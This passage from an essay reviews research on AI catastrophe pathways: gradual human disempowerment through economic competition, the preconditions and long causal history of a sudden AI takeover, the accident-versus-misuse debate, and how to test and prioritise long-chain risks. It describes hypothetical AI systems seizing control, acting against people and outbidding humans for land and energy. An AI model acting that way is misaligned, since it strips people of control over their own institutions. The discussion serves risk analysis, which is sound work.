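| Competition pushes firms and governments to hand over decisions too | Automated systems already make some decisions in trading and logistics, but people still run the organisations |
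| Institutions that need people less also serve them less | Some governments that live on oil revenue are less accountable to citizens, though they still need human officials and soldiers |
| Failure in one institution spreads to others | Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes |
| People permanently lose the power to reverse the change | None |

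Most of the argument depends on the third link, and oil states are an imperfect test of it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions predate the oil. Institutions might also survive AI taking over much of the work if people strengthen them beforehand.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an additional early link in the causal chain. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who rely heavily on AI will compete with people who do not. If the heavy users' work reflects the AI's judgement more than their own and still sells better, human values could lose influence while humans still have jobs.

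The outcome could take two forms. In the milder one, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford to live. Chin's flowchart for gradual loss of control traces a version of the extreme case, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. The milder form would be harder to detect, because the economy would be growing and most people might feel better off.

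### The long history of a sudden takeover

Before an AI system could seize control, a company would have to build it and give it access to the outside world, regulators would have to allow this or fail to stop it, and people would have to miss or ignore the warning signs. David Krueger points out in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of doom involve developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners on safety. Yet writers on AI often treat a takeover as one event. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks of any existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

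Earlier harms could also make a takeover easier. Bales argues that if governments and companies have handed most decisions to AI, a system would need less ability to take over the rest, and a weaker drive for power would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. A society weakened by other crises would also be slower to notice and resist a takeover. He accepts that those crises might make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage.

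As with the Tempe crash, the length of the chain depends on where the analysis starts. The chain to a takeover is short if the analysis starts when the system begins acting against people, and long if it starts with the decision to build the system. Christiano would place the blame at the point where people lost control, even if no machine had yet attacked anyone.

Krueger mainly objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when the developers should have known better, and that "misuse" implies someone malicious, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks the danger comes mostly from ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

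Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that when a company sells a faulty product, the word "accident" leads people to blame the company. People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. To Shah, the word "structural" sounds as if no person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that without the structural description, people would just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that make them careless.

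These positions are compatible. Someone can blame Boeing for its design decisions and also ask how competition with Airbus influenced them. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the same discussion, described a case that is harder to fit into the two categories. Two countries each tell their AI systems to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone. The systems did what their owners wanted, so "accident" is a poor description, but neither country has to be a villain. Byrnes considered such cases exceptions, while Krueger thinks most of the risk is structural.

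### Which risks to work on first

Some researchers worry that attention goes to the harms that are easiest to analyse. Hoffmann's incident study counted only harms with a direct link to a system's behaviour, and California's "single incident" rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. Neither restriction reflects how large the excluded harms might be. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found that the large-scale risks they described rarely had a single source and tended to accumulate. The causes listed in the papers include the difficulty of recognising harm and uncertainty about who is responsible. The review did not assess whether the risks were plausible.

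If harms are dangerous partly because they are hard to detect, clear evidence of them may come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms accumulate to receive as much attention as research on how a superintelligence might fail.

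However, a neglected risk is not necessarily large, and working on it would not necessarily help. Suppose a short-chain catastrophe has a probability of 1%, and a known safeguard would cut this by half a percentage point. Suppose also that a long-chain catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and a research programme that costs the same as the safeguard would cut this by two percentage points if it succeeded. The programme is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 25%. Nobody can measure that chance, or the 10%, so reasonable people can disagree about priorities even if they agree about the safeguard.

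Sceptics also object that stories about long causal chains are hard to refute. If nothing terrible happens for ten years, a supporter can answer that the damage is still accumulating. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so it is unclear what evidence would count against the model. Meanwhile, researchers who spend their time on such scenarios are not working on dangers they could reduce now.

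Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the world is this complex, and that researchers should respond with better monitoring and computer simulations. She is right that simplicity does not make a story more likely to be true. But monitoring can test her model only if someone first specifies which results would count against it.

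A claim about a long causal chain is easier to test one link at a time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions they make. If these figures rose for a decade and governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would be evidence against the third link in their chain. Some claims about short chains are hard to refute too. Decades without an accidental nuclear war do not rule out a risk of 1% a year. Engineers can, however, test a safeguard against false warnings in an afternoon, while testing whether governments still listen to people they no longer need could take a generation.

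Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies moving towards disaster without serious opposition. People have usually fought over new technologies, and the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off protests and political movements that change how it develops.

"Only" is too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that those who resist will lose out to competitors who do not, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion. The argument is reasonable, but they have little evidence that this pressure would defeat every kind of resistance. Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička thinks the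 conflict over AI could itself become one of the most serious disruptions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a longer chain offers more places to intervene, a reply to the sceptics that does not depend on forecasting. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen, halving the probability of each reduces the risk from that path by a factor of 32, even though each measure alone would only halve it. The chain in Petrov's case offered only a few places to intervene, and he had minutes to act.

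The calculation is too optimistic if people or companies find a way around each measure. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to evade costly limits on AI, and countries that accept such limits to fall behind those that do not. Fixing one link can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will have money but will depend on a government that no longer needs them. The researchers therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as a way to gain time, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

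One way round this is to look for measures that help on many paths. Bales suggests preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to discuss problems and cooperate, because both matter on every path he considers. Better protection for power grids would reduce ordinary cyberattacks today, remove the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario and make a sudden takeover harder. Sceptics and supporters of the long-chain accounts could back such a measure for different reasons. They would still compete for money for measures that address only one kind of risk, such as a second sensor for missile warnings or a ten-year study of whether governments still respond to their citizens.
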